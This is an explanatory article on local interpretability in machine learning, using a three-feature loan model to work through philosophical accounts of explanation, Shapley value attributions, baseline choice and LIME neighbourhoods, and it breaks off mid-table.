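# Local interpretability: when one model output counts as explained, and whether the same methods explain groups of outputs

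## What a local explanation is and what it leaves out

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave one particular output, such as rejecting a loan application or marking a card payment as fraud. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. Researchers study both under the names interpretable machine learning and explainable AI. A customer who asks why the bank refused her a loan wants a local explanation, because a general description of the bank's model would not tell her what in her own application led to the refusal.

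### A loan model and its full trace

Suppose a lender uses a model, meaning a rule that turns inputs into a result, to decide which loan applicants to approve. Its inputs are whether an applicant's income is steady, whether their debt is low, and whether their credit history is long. Each input variable is a feature, and its value for one applicant, such as "high debt", is a feature value. The model approves anyone who has a steady income and either low debt or a long credit history, or both. Three yes/no features make eight types of applicant, assumed here to be equally common, and the model approves three of them. It rejects our example applicant, who has steady income, high debt and a short credit history.

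The output is whatever the model returns for one case, such as a score, a label or a text. The loan model returns a label, but many credit models return a score, such as an estimated probability that the borrower will default. The lender then picks a decision threshold and might, for example, refuse a loan to anyone above 20%. A decision is an output that someone has acted on. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, similarly defines a prediction as a system's primary output and notes that decisions and actions can follow it. An explanation of the output may therefore not fully explain the decision. If the model puts the risk at 21%, "why 21%?" is a question about the model and the applicant. "Why no loan?" is also about the lender's choice of 20%, because the same applicant would have got the loan at a threshold of 25%. In the three-feature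 model, approval is 1 and rejection is 0, so any threshold in between gives the same decisions.

The full trace is the complete record of the steps by which the model computed an output. For the rejected applicant it runs:

1. Is debt low or the history long? No.
2. Is income steady, and was the answer to step 1 yes? No.
3. Reject.

The short answer is "high debt and short history".

The saving is trivial here but enormous in a real credit model. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model that the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. It combines 291 conventional features, such as credit-bureau scores and average spending, with the customer's raw transactions, which enter a neural network as a string of up to 2,048 tokens (short coded units for an amount, a date or a piece of the description).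 The network has about 330 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication per token, so a full-length history takes something like 700 billion multiplications. Reading that trace aloud at one multiplication a second would take more than 20,000 years. Banks also have an incentive to build larger models. *PRAGMA* (2026), on a family of banking models from Revolut, reports large gains in credit scoring as the models grow from 10 million parameters to 1 billion.

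The length of a trace depends on how many operations the model performs, but this doesn't determine the length of the short answer, which depends on how many feature values made a difference to this output. A model with a billion parameters may reject someone for one reason. But if a score depends slightly on each of 291 features, it has no two-item explanation, and a list of the top few features will miss most of what produced it.

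An explanation can leave out the steps that produced an output. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out that nobody expects people to explain a decision by reporting the signals in their neurons, and they see no need to trace the bits through a machine either. They require that an explanation let an observer work out how far a given input determined or influenced the output.

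Besides the steps, the short answer leaves out how the model treats other applicants. Suppose a second lender's model ignores income and approves anyone with low debt or a long history. It approves six of the eight types of applicant, while the first lender's model approves three. Yet it rejects the same applicant, and "high debt and short history" is just as true of that rejection, so the applicant cannot tell from the explanation alone which model was used. The explanation also leaves out where the rule came from. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a lender whose model turns out to have used race improperly. They say that finding is enough of an explanation for the law, and that the company may or may not choose to investigate whether bad training data or a bad algorithm was the cause.

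### One output among the things one might explain

*Scope of Interpretability*, a section of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists five things a person might want to understand, each with its own question. The right-hand column below gives the answers for the loan model, assuming the lender's software learned the rule from past loans.

| What needs explaining | Question | Answer for the loan model |
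|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | How does it produce a model? | It searches past loans for the rule that best separates repaid loans from defaults |
| The whole model | How does the trained model arrive at its outputs? | It approves steady income together with low debt or a long history |
| Parts of the model | How does each part affect the outputs? | Low debt and a long history can stand in for each other |
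| A single prediction | Why this output for this case? | High debt and short history |
| A group of predictions | Why these outputs for these cases? | Of the five rejected types, four lack steady income and the fifth has high debt and a short history |

Knowing the learning algorithm tells the applicant very little, since the same algorithm would have produced a different rule from different loans. *Dimensions of Interpretability*, course slides from LMU Munich, describes how researchers refit the model on resampled data to explain the learning procedure, but keep the model fixed to explain a deployed model, such as the one the applicant dealt with.

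Understanding the whole model would be better, but Molnar doubts that people can do this for models with more than a handful of parameters. He argues that nobody can really picture even a linear model (a weighted sum) with five features. So people look at parts of the model, such as a single weight, but a weight makes sense only with the other features held fixed. In a model of house prices, for example, the weight on the number of rooms can be negative even though more rooms don't make houses cheaper in general. The model already has a separate weight for floor area, and at a given area buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms.

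Molnar expects local explanations to be more accurate than global ones in some cases, because a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. His example is an apartment of 100 square metres. Price may have a nonlinear relationship with size across the whole market, but if this apartment's size is varied by up to 10 square metres in either direction, its predicted price may well change linearly.

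A model may also not behave like a weighted sum near a given input, as the loan model shows. Changing the rejected applicant's high debt to low, or the short history to a long one, is enough for approval. If the effects of the two changes simply added up, making both would move the output twice as far as making either, but it moves the output the same distance, from rejection to approval. Even this very small model stops behaving like a weighted sum one step from the applicant. Molnar's argument gives a reason to try local methods, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular neighbourhood will be simple.

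The Munich slides make a stronger case for local explanations. Features interact, so the same feature affects different cases differently, and averages hide this. Over all eight types, low debt raises the approval rate from 1/4 to 1/2. This global statement is correct, but it doesn't describe the effect on any individual. Low debt turns rejection into approval for people with steady income and a short history. It changes nothing for everyone else, because they either lack steady income or already qualify through a long history.

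### Simple models and explanations after the fact

A lender can make its outputs explainable in two ways. It can use only models simple enough for people to read, which is called intrinsic interpretability or interpretability by design. Or it can train whatever model performs best and apply an explanation method afterwards, which is called post hoc interpretability. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in the current edition of Molnar's book, divides post hoc methods into two kinds. Model-specific methods examine the internal workings of one type of model. Model-agnostic methods change the inputs, record what the model returns and summarise the results. For example, switching the applicant's debt from high to low and rerunning the loan model is a simple model-agnostic test.

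Readable models are appealing because the trace seems to serve as the explanation. Decision trees are the standard example. As a tree, the loan model might reject an applicant by this path: income steady? yes; debt low? no; history long? no; reject. Molnar, like most people in the field, treats that path as explaining the output. But the path contains three feature values, and two of them, high debt and a short history, are enough for rejection even without steady income. Moving the debt question to the top of the tree removes the unnecessary fact from this path but adds one to another path. An applicant with low debt and no steady income is then rejected by a path that includes both facts, although the lack of steady income was enough.

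Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found the same surplus in almost every set of trees they examined, including trees from textbooks and surveys. In published trees optimised to be small and readable, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained something that the output did not need. One path tested five features when two were enough. They also proved that no method of building the tree can always avoid this. Take the rule "yes if at least one of *m* features is yes". Any tree that computes it correctly has a path that tests all *m* features and ends in yes, even though the last feature alone guarantees that output. So even in models that people chose for their readability, the trace can include features that the explanation does not need. In these trees, however, Izza and colleagues' algorithms can remove the surplus in negligible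 time.

Lenders also have a reason to prefer models that nobody can interpret. Braithwaite and colleagues found that nuFormer improved on the bank's existing production model by 1.25% in relative terms, on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people who will default above people who will not. They put this at three times the typical gain from a successful model update. *Methods Overview* does not count the older model's type as interpretable either, since it adds together a large number of decision trees.

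The lender gives up the guarantee that the explanation matches the model. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. It is faithful if it is true of the model, whether or not people find it convincing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as splitting a single prediction into a contribution from each feature. Attribution methods amount to another model on top of the first, and the chapter *Methods Overview* questions their use where someone has to justify a high-stakes decision.

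The boundary between reading a model directly and explaining it post hoc is loose. One can explain a linear model's output by multiplying each feature value by its weight and subtracting the average of that product over the data. Most people would call this reading the model, but the resulting numbers are also the model's Shapley values, one of the best-known post hoc attributions.

### Groups of outputs and groups of features

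Molnar describes two ways to explain a group of predictions. One is to treat the group as the entire dataset and apply global methods to it. The other is to explain each prediction separately and then list or aggregate the results. The Munich slides illustrate why a group might be worth explaining in its own right, using a model whose predictions vary by hour of the day. The curve averaged over all days mixes two patterns. Working days have a morning and an evening peak, while days off have a single peak in the late morning.

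Grouping features is easy to confuse with grouping outputs, but it only makes the terms of an explanation coarser, and there is still one output to explain. An analyst explaining an image classifier may work with patches of the image instead of single pixels. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe clinical systems that take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient, where a doctor would use one word, such as "sepsis", for a whole set of them. Explanations of Nubank's model need similar grouping, since a token for the month of March explains nothing, while "spending rose for several months before the due date" might, and would cover many tokens.

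In the loan model, grouping features could mean merging debt and history into "credit standing". The rejected applicant then gets a shorter explanation, "poor credit standing", but doesn't learn that fixing either one would have been enough. Grouping outputs would mean explaining all five rejected types together while keeping the three features separate. An auditor might well do both.

Two questions remain open. The first, for the single applicant, is what standard "high debt and short history" must meet to count as an explanation, given how much it omits and that "mattered" can mean several different things. The second, for an auditor with ten thousand rejections on file, is whether the methods that explain one output can also explain many together.

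## Why a few feature values can explain an output without the full trace

"High debt and short history" leaves out every step of the computation and most of how the model treats other people. The case for calling it an explanation anyway rests on three claims:

1. To explain an event is to give information about what it depended on.
2. That information can be partial.
3. A model's output depends on the feature values it received.

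If all three claims are true, naming a few of the feature values that an output depended on explains it at least partly. Philosophers worked out the first two for events such as car crashes and radioactive decay, well before anyone applied them to machine learning.

### Explaining with part of the story

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a crash that involved an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. The crash depended on all of these, and also on the availability of petrol, the building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Nobody could recite the whole causal history. One investigator may call the tyre the cause and another the driver's drinking without disagreeing about what happened. They have picked different parts of the same history because they want to know different things, such as what someone could have fixed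 or who was to blame. Lewis concludes that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history.

Lewis sets a very low bar for "some". In his example, a doctor says that opium put a patient to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. Lewis points out that this seemingly empty explanation rules out at least one story, in which opium is inert and the merchants who sell it sneak in and give the patient a real sleeping drug.

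Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, reaches a similar view by imagining an ideal text for each event, containing all the relevant laws, facts and mechanisms. A statement carries explanatory information if it would help someone who had never seen this text answer questions about it, so explanations fall on a scale. "Because it was unstable" gives little information about why a muon (a short-lived particle) decayed, but it rules out a collision with another particle. "Because that rock contains uranium" is a somewhat better explanation of a clicking Geiger counter, and a physics textbook would be much better than either. Railton admits he has no worked-out account of this kind of information, so the scale is only a rough guide.

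The rejected applicant's explanation does well by this standard. An ideal text for the loan model would contain the model's rule, her three feature values and the steps leading to the rejection. Her explanation gives two of the values. If the lender means that these two were enough for a rejection, it also tells her that the model must reject anyone else who shares them. "High debt" alone would be less informative, but it would still tell her part of what the ideal text contains.

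Neither philosopher says how poor an explanation can be before it no longer counts as an explanation. Lewis thinks people will readily call the same inadequate answer either a bad explanation or no explanation at all, and that philosophers don't need to decide which it is. But a lender with a duty to explain its decisions does need to decide whether an inadequate answer counts as an explanation.

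### Finding what the output depended on

In James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X is a cause of Y if changing X, while leaving alone anything else that might affect Y, changes Y. This is how a controlled experiment works. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) applies the account to model outputs, using the example of Jack, a patient whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease. Jack and his doctor ask why, and the software company replies that they should trust the model because it is accurate. A better answer would come from lowering the heart rate in Jack's record, keeping everything else the same, and running the model again. If the diagnosis disappears, his heart rate was responsible for it.

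Watson takes three conditions from Woodward. The explanation must describe the case and the relevant regularities at least approximately correctly. The feature values it cites must be enough to produce the output. Some other setting of those features must change the output, and the explanation must correctly describe the result. "High debt and short history" meets all three conditions because the applicant has both, they lead to rejection, and changing either one leads to approval. "Steady income" fails because the model would also have rejected her without it.

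Sometimes an output changes only when several features are changed together. For example, a model might reject a loan applicant who has no steady income, high debt and a short credit history. No single change would get the loan approved, but changing income and debt together would. A test that changes one feature at a time would therefore wrongly show that the rejection didn't depend on any feature.

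Models are unusually easy to test this way. A lender can change one value and rerun its model as often as it likes, whereas nobody can rerun a crash with a new tyre. We can therefore check the third claim, that outputs depend on feature values, directly for each output.

Lewis and Railton allow an explanation to omit details, but Strevens argues in *Depth* that a good explanation must omit any that affect how an event happens without affecting whether it happens. It should give the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the event or makes it highly probable. For the rejected applicant, we can start with the rule and all three feature values. Rejection still follows if we leave the steady income out of the explanation. It no longer follows if we also leave out the short history, because the model approves people with steady income, high debt and a long history. So the explanation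 keeps only two of the feature values, high debt and short history, and by this standard the full trace contains too much.

Under Strevens's standard, an explanation of why a score was exactly 21% can't leave out any feature if every feature contributed a little. An explanation of why the score was above the lender's threshold may be able to leave some out, since removing a small contribution could change the exact score without taking it below the threshold.

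### Rather than what?

"Why 21%?" could mean why 21% rather than 20%, or why 21% rather than the 3% that a typical applicant gets. The answers may involve different features. Attribution methods handle this by choosing a baseline, but the issue is older than them. Philosophers call questions like "why this rather than that?" contrastive, and Tim Miller brought the idea into AI research. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, illustrates it with the question of why Adam ate the apple. If the question is why Adam ate it rather than someone else, the answer may be that nobody else was there. If it is why he ate an apple rather than the pie, the answer may be that he was watching his diet.

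Suppose the rejected applicant compares herself with a neighbour who got a loan and has steady income, low debt and a short credit history. Only debt explains the difference, because both have short credit histories. Contrasts also exclude real but irrelevant causes, such as the electricity powering the lender's computer, which both decisions depended on.

Miller suggested that all explanations are contrastive. Räz disagrees, noting that if a model is simple enough, one can answer an open "why?" by describing its whole rule. He also points out that a contrast can leave out what needs explaining. A lender that tells applicants what they would have to change takes its own model for granted, though perhaps it should use a different one. If another lender requires only steady income, an applicant who asks "Why did you reject me when they would have approved me?" is asking about both lenders'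 rules, and "high debt and short history" is at best a partial answer.

### Four accounts of explanation applied to a neural network

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that we can already explain neural networks using accounts of explanation that philosophers developed for science in general. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In clinical use, it agreed with experts on 90% of images across four density categories, and on 94% when the only choices were dense and not dense.

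| Account | What does the explaining | For the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Laws and facts from which the event follows | The architecture, every weight and the image's input values, from which the classification follows |
| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws and facts that make the event probable | The training procedure and data, which make accurate outputs probable |
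| Causal-mechanical | Physical processes and interactions that led to the event | The operations of each layer and the signals passing between nodes |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the event | Nodes and layers that receive, process and send signals, from input to output |

The inductive-statistical version explains why the network is usually right, but not why it classified a particular patient's image as dense. The other three versions address the single image, but they use something close to the full trace.

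Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects all four applications. He points out that Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological account, required laws to be general, while a list of one network's weights contains only particular facts. He regards talk of signals as an analogy, since the nodes pass numbers to each other. He also argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This last objection is weak, because a hospital that runs the network has the weights on file, even though nobody could work them out from the data. The point about laws is stronger, but it barely weakens the case for short explanations, which requires only that the output depend on the input. Changing the image can change the classification, whether or not we call that link a law or a physical cause. Páez thinks an account like Woodward's would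 suit machine learning better than these four.

Erasmus and colleagues don't claim that patients could follow such explanations. They call it "interpretation" when people turn an explanation into a more understandable one, and they classify interpretations in three ways.

An interpretation is partial if it still explains the same thing, and total if it changes every part of the explanation, including the description of what needs explaining. Replacing the loan trace with "high debt and short history" is partial, since both explain the same rejection. In an explanation of why some variable *v* matters to a classification, replacing *v* throughout with "white tissue on the X-ray" is total.

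An interpretation is local if it covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covers, and the original is global by comparison. For example, if a network returns the absolute value of a number, its rule for positive numbers simplifies to "return the input". Similarly, for applicants with steady income, the loan rule simplifies to "approve if debt is low or the history is long".

Finally, an approximative interpretation replaces the original function with a simpler one that gives similar outputs, while an isomorphic interpretation keeps the original structure but describes it in more familiar terms. The rule "approve anyone with steady income" approximates the loan model well, since the two agree on seven of the eight types of applicant. They disagree only on our applicant's type, which the rule would approve and the model rejects.

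"High debt and short history" is a partial, local interpretation. It leaves out a great deal, but it is not an approximation, because nothing in it is false.

### An irrelevant fact and an unreadable trace

Suppose the lender gives its reasons as "steady income, high debt and short history". All three are true of the applicant, the model checked all three, and together with the rule they imply rejection, but steady income is irrelevant to that result. In the philosophers' example of hexed salt, someone casts a spell on salt, drops it into water and cites the spell as part of why it dissolved. Erasmus and colleagues hold that an irrelevant premise makes a deductive-nomological explanation markedly worse, but that it is still an explanation.

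That seems too lenient for the loan case. The applicant could reasonably conclude that her steady income counted against her. If explaining an output means giving information about what it depended on, the lender has given her some false information, because the rejection did not depend on her steady income. Woodward's and Strevens's tests both exclude steady income from the explanation. So a feature value can be true of the applicant and appear in the computation without helping to explain the output. The surplus features that Izza and colleagues found in decision-tree paths fail for the same reason.

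The opposite case is a lender that hands over the full trace of a large network, with its hundreds of billions of multiplications. Erasmus and colleagues count this as an explanation. They argue that added complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but can't stop it from being one, just as a valid deduction remains valid however long it gets. Räz disagrees, because nobody can grasp the entire history of an output. Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) likewise treats explanations as acts of communication that should help a particular audience understand.

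Lewis distinguishes two senses of "explanation", which removes much of the disagreement. An explanation can be a body of information, possibly too long for anyone to state, or the act of conveying information to someone. The trace is an explanation only in the first sense. An applicant who asks "why?" is asking for the second, and handing her the trace would not explain the output to her.

An applicant who read the full trace might still not know why the lender turned her down, because the trace records only what the model computed for her actual debt. To learn whether low debt would have changed the result, she would have to redo the calculation with low debt. She could use the trace to do this, but it doesn't show which feature values made a difference. If someone tells her which ones did, she has an explanation without needing the trace.

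### Explanations that depart from the model

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining complex models after the fact. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote, in a passage that Páez quotes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, so people could use the explanation instead. She recommends using readable models in the first place.

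This is a good argument against an explanation that substitutes for the model, like the steady-income rule that gets seven types of applicant right and the eighth wrong. It doesn't work against "high debt and short history were enough for rejection". That statement is exactly true of the model, although it describes only part of the model's behavior. A lender couldn't use it in place of the model, because it doesn't specify which applicants to approve.

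Many popular methods do rely on substitutes, though. LIME, for example, makes altered versions of a case, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for them, and treats the features with large weights as the important ones. The weighted sum works quite differently from a neural network and sometimes gives different outputs. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the original model and LIME often scored lower.

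Fleisher accepts that such explanations work differently from the model and sometimes disagree with it. He argues that they can still provide understanding, because scientists also explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. Biologists have used a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. These deliberate falsehoods are called idealizations, and Fleisher lists three ways they help. They make a model simple enough to follow, show which factors make no difference (often by setting them to zero), and let people focus on one causal pattern among many.

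He finds all three in LIME. A person could calculate its weighted sum on paper, it greys out the parts of an image that it treats as unimportant, and it tests only small changes to the case. LIME can also reveal something true. In one well-known example, it showed that a classifier was relying on the snow in the background to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies.

Fleisher's reply shows that departing from the model doesn't always ruin an explanation, but it doesn't establish whether a particular departure is harmless. He concedes that a mistake can also make a model simpler, that different methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that people can manipulate some of these methods. He proposes judging these explanations as scientists judge their own models, by criteria such as how well they fit and predict the evidence.

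Sullivan asks for more specific conditions and gives an example of an idealization that went wrong. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a nitrogen pollution model that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped. The gas law is also false, but it works because, at low pressure and high temperature, interactions between molecules barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can confirm this by adding the interactions back in.

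For an explanation of a model to count as a successful idealization, Sullivan requires that:

- it has a purpose that suits the situation;
- it uses a way of simplifying that people can justify for that purpose;
- it passes a test showing that the simplification does what it should;
- the people who receive it understand what it is for and where it stops being accurate.

Sullivan adapts one possible test from Strevens, which is to remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the model's output stays the same. "High debt and short history" passes, because the model rejects the applicant with or without steady income. "High debt" alone fails, because a long history would have got the applicant the loan. Another test is to compare outputs across many cases, but an explanation can match the model's outputs while naming the wrong features. Sullivan cites researchers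 who designed classifiers so that both LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, missed the most important feature. She concludes that the leading methods probably distort factors that make a difference.

Her conditions leave some decisions open. A model usually needs a value for every feature, so removing a feature means choosing what to replace it with. She considers a weaker test, which an explanation need only pass with high probability, and suggests that 80% may be too low, but doesn't say what would be high enough. She also knew of no experiment that applied the removal test to methods like LIME. The algorithms of Izza and colleagues do something very close to the removal test for decision trees.

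The purposes of an explanation can also conflict. An applicant may want to know both why the model rejected her and what she could do to get a loan. If the main reason was her race, which she can't change, presenting advice about what to change as the explanation would hide that reason.

Rudin's alternative avoids these problems wherever a readable model performs as well as a complex one. Räz cites evidence that readable models often do so on tabular data, such as the columns of a loan application, and agrees that people should prefer them in those cases. Rudin's argument helps less when a complex model is clearly more accurate and people intend to use it regardless.

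### A cause of the output may not justify it

The applicant may want to know both why the model rejected her and whether the lender had a good reason to turn her down. Fleisher calls an answer to the second question a normative explanation, one that gives the moral reasons for treating someone in a certain way. He argues that it must at least be true and understandable. If the lender says it rejected her because her low income signalled a risk of default, but the decision was based on something else, the lender has not given her the explanation it owes her.

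However, it isn't enough for an explanation to be true and understandable. Watson describes a neural network that researchers trained to help decide which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It gave patients with asthma a low probability of dying, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. If deleting asthma from a patient's record raises her predicted risk, then "because she has asthma" correctly explains her low score, but it would be a terrible reason to send her home.

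The explanation in this case is faithful to the model, and the model learned a real pattern in the hospital's records. But it would be a mistake to use the prediction to decide who can safely go without care. Recognizing that mistake requires knowing how doctors treated the patients in the data, which no test of the model's inputs and outputs would reveal.

Likewise, high debt and a short credit history caused the loan rejection whether or not they predict default, and whether or not it is fair to refuse someone a loan because she hasn't borrowed before. Evidence about borrowers could settle whether they predict default, but deciding what is fair also requires a moral judgement. The applicant still needs the causal explanation, because she can't object to the lender's use of her credit history until she knows that it counted against her. Fleisher similarly points out that an accurate explanation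 can reveal that a decision had no good justification. Rudin's readable models would make a bad rule easier to find, but someone would still have to argue that it was bad.

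## Influence as a share of the output: Shapley values and local linear models

The explanation "high debt and short history" gives the feature values behind the rejection but not how much each one contributed. An attribution gives every feature a number for its share in one output. In most methods, the shares add up to the difference between that output and a baseline output, which comes from the case or population chosen for comparison.

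Shares are easy to find if the model is a weighted sum, because each feature then adds its own amount whatever the values of the other features. They are harder to find in the loan model, which rejects the applicant because she has both a short history and high debt. Either one alone would not have led to rejection, so there is no obvious way to divide the rejection between them.

### Shapley values

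In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way for players to divide a payoff they had earned together. To use his method on a model, we treat the features as players and the output as the payoff. We also need a value for each incomplete group of players, which here means an output for an applicant when we know only some of their feature values. One option is to average the model's outputs over everyone who shares the known values. This average is 3/8, the overall approval rate, when we know nothing about the applicant, and 3/4 when we know only that they have steady income.

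We reveal the rejected applicant's values one at a time and record how much each one changes the average. If we reveal her income first, the average rises from 3/8 to 3/4. Her high debt then lowers it to 1/2, and her short history lowers it to 0. The changes depend on the order, so Shapley's method averages each value's change over all six orders.

| Order | Steady income | High debt | Short history |
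|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Income, history, debt | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Debt, income, history | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Debt, history, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| History, income, debt | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| History, debt, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

Every row adds up to −3/8, which is the applicant's output, 0, minus the approval rate, 3/8. For any number of features *d*, the share of feature *i* is:

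φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the average output when we know only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change from revealing feature *i* next. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With three features, that fraction is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second. High debt therefore gets 1/3 × (−1/8) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/3 × (−1/2) = −7/24.

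Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff, here the output minus the baseline's output.
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each share is the sum of the shares under those two functions.

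The proof starts with the simplest value functions, in which the players earn a joint payoff only if every member of some group takes part. Players outside the group get nothing, by the dummy axiom, and the members split the payoff equally, by symmetry and efficiency. Every other value function is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so additivity determines the shares in all remaining cases. Additivity is also useful for explaining a model that averages many smaller models, because each feature's share is then the average of its shares in the smaller models, though it may seem the least natural requirement for an explanation.

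SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known software for computing these shares. Sarpong and Commey explain that an exact calculation needs v for every subset of the features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20. The 291 conventional features in Nubank's credit model, for example, have about 4 × 10⁸⁷ subsets. Software therefore usually samples the subsets or orders. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

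Averaging over orders can hide how features work together. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a model on Titanic passenger data. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. When they revealed his sex, then his class, then his age, his class lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points and his age raised it by 81. When they revealed his age before his class, his age added 27 points and his class added 48. Being in second class helped small children a great deal but hardly helped adults. SHAP gave his class +24 points, which doesn't show that the effect of class depended on age.

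The loan shares have the same limitation. They add up correctly when all three values are known, but they don't give the approval rate when we know only some. Starting from 3/8 and adding the shares for high debt and short history gives −5/24, but the approval rate for people with both is 0. Steady income gets +5/24 although it adds nothing once we know the other two values. *MinShap* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing which variables to keep in a dataset: a variable that adds no information once all the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value.

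### Compared with whom?

The shares above compare the applicant with a population in which the model rejects five people out of eight. She might prefer to compare herself with an approved applicant who has steady income, low debt and a long history. We start with the approved applicant's values and replace them with hers one at a time. Replacing income changes nothing, since both have steady income. Replacing only debt or only history also changes nothing, but replacing both turns approval into rejection. Whichever of the two is replaced later changes the output, and each is later in half of the orders, so each gets −1/2.

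| Baseline | Baseline's output | Steady income | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 3/8 | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |
| Approved applicant with all three advantages | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Approved neighbour with steady income, low debt and a short history | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Rejected applicant with none of the advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The share due to her short history is undefined until someone chooses a baseline, and it ranges from 0 to −1/2 across these four. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing its use of credit history could choose the neighbour as the baseline and truthfully report a share of zero. The last row can also arise by accident, because many gradient-based tools use an input of all zeros as the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey note. If the lender's data uses 0 for unsteady income, high debt and a short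 history, that baseline is the rejected applicant with no advantages, and every share is zero.

For someone who wants to know why she didn't get a loan, approved applicants seem a better baseline than the whole population, most of whom didn't get one either. Averaging the shares over all three approved types gives 0, −1/2 and −1/2. Steady income then gets no share, which agrees with Woodward's and Strevens's tests, by which it didn't help explain the rejection.

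### Two ways to remove a feature

To treat someone's debt as unknown, the software fills in values for it and averages the results. It can draw these values from the whole population or only from people who share the person's known values. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree only if the features are statistically independent, as they are when all eight types of applicant are equally common.

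Real features are rarely independent. Suppose a 19-year-old applies for a loan, and the software removes the length of her credit history by replacing it with values drawn from other people. Some draws will pair her age with 30 years of credit history. No such person exists, so the model never learned from one and its output may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the attribution for her application.

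Conditional removal avoids creating impossible applicants, but it has a different problem. Suppose the lender's applicants with low debt always have a long history, those with high debt always have a short one, and the four remaining types of applicant are equally common. Another lender's model ignores history and approves anyone with steady income and low debt. The two models then agree on every real applicant. The table gives the rejected applicant's shares, measured against the whole population, in the order income, debt, history.

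| Model | Independent removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original loan model | +1/6, −5/24, −5/24 | +1/12, −1/6, −1/6 |
| Model that ignores history | +1/8, −3/8, 0 | +1/12, −1/6, −1/6 |

Conditional removal gives history a share of −1/6 even in the model that never uses it, because knowing that someone has a short history also tells us that they have high debt. The dummy axiom still holds, since it applies only to features that never change v, and history changes v here even though it doesn't affect the model's calculation. Independent removal gives history a share of zero, as one would hope, but it can distinguish the two models only by running them on people with high debt and a long history, and there are no such people.

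An applicant who wants to know whether the lender's model used her credit history needs independent removal. Conditional removal suits someone who wants to know what that history indicates about the likely output, but the averages it requires are hard to estimate when there are many features. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, removes features independently by default, and TreeSHAP offers both methods.

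### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

Molnar's chapter *Local Model-Agnostic Methods* classes both LIME and Shapley values as attribution methods that describe a prediction as a sum of feature effects. LIME gets its effects from a local surrogate, a simple model that it fits to the complex model's outputs near one case. It does so in four steps:

1. Perturb the case, for example by deleting words from a text or changing entries in a loan application.
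2. Run the complex model on each altered version.
3. Give each version a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, so that errors on close versions count for more, and report its coefficients.

With only three features, we can fit the linear model to all eight types of applicant instead of a sample. Let 1 stand for steady income, low debt and a long history, and 0 for their opposites. If all eight types get equal weight, the coefficients are 0.75 for income and 0.25 each for debt and history. Each coefficient is the difference in approval rate between people with a 1 for that feature and people with a 0. For instance, the model approves 3/4 of people with steady income and nobody without it. If the fit uses only the applicant and the three people who differ from her in one feature, the coefficients are 0 for income and 1 each for debt and history,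 so income goes from being the most important feature to having no importance.

The change between these extremes is gradual. Suppose that each further difference from the applicant multiplies a version's weight by a fixed factor:

| Factor for each further difference | Income | Debt | History |
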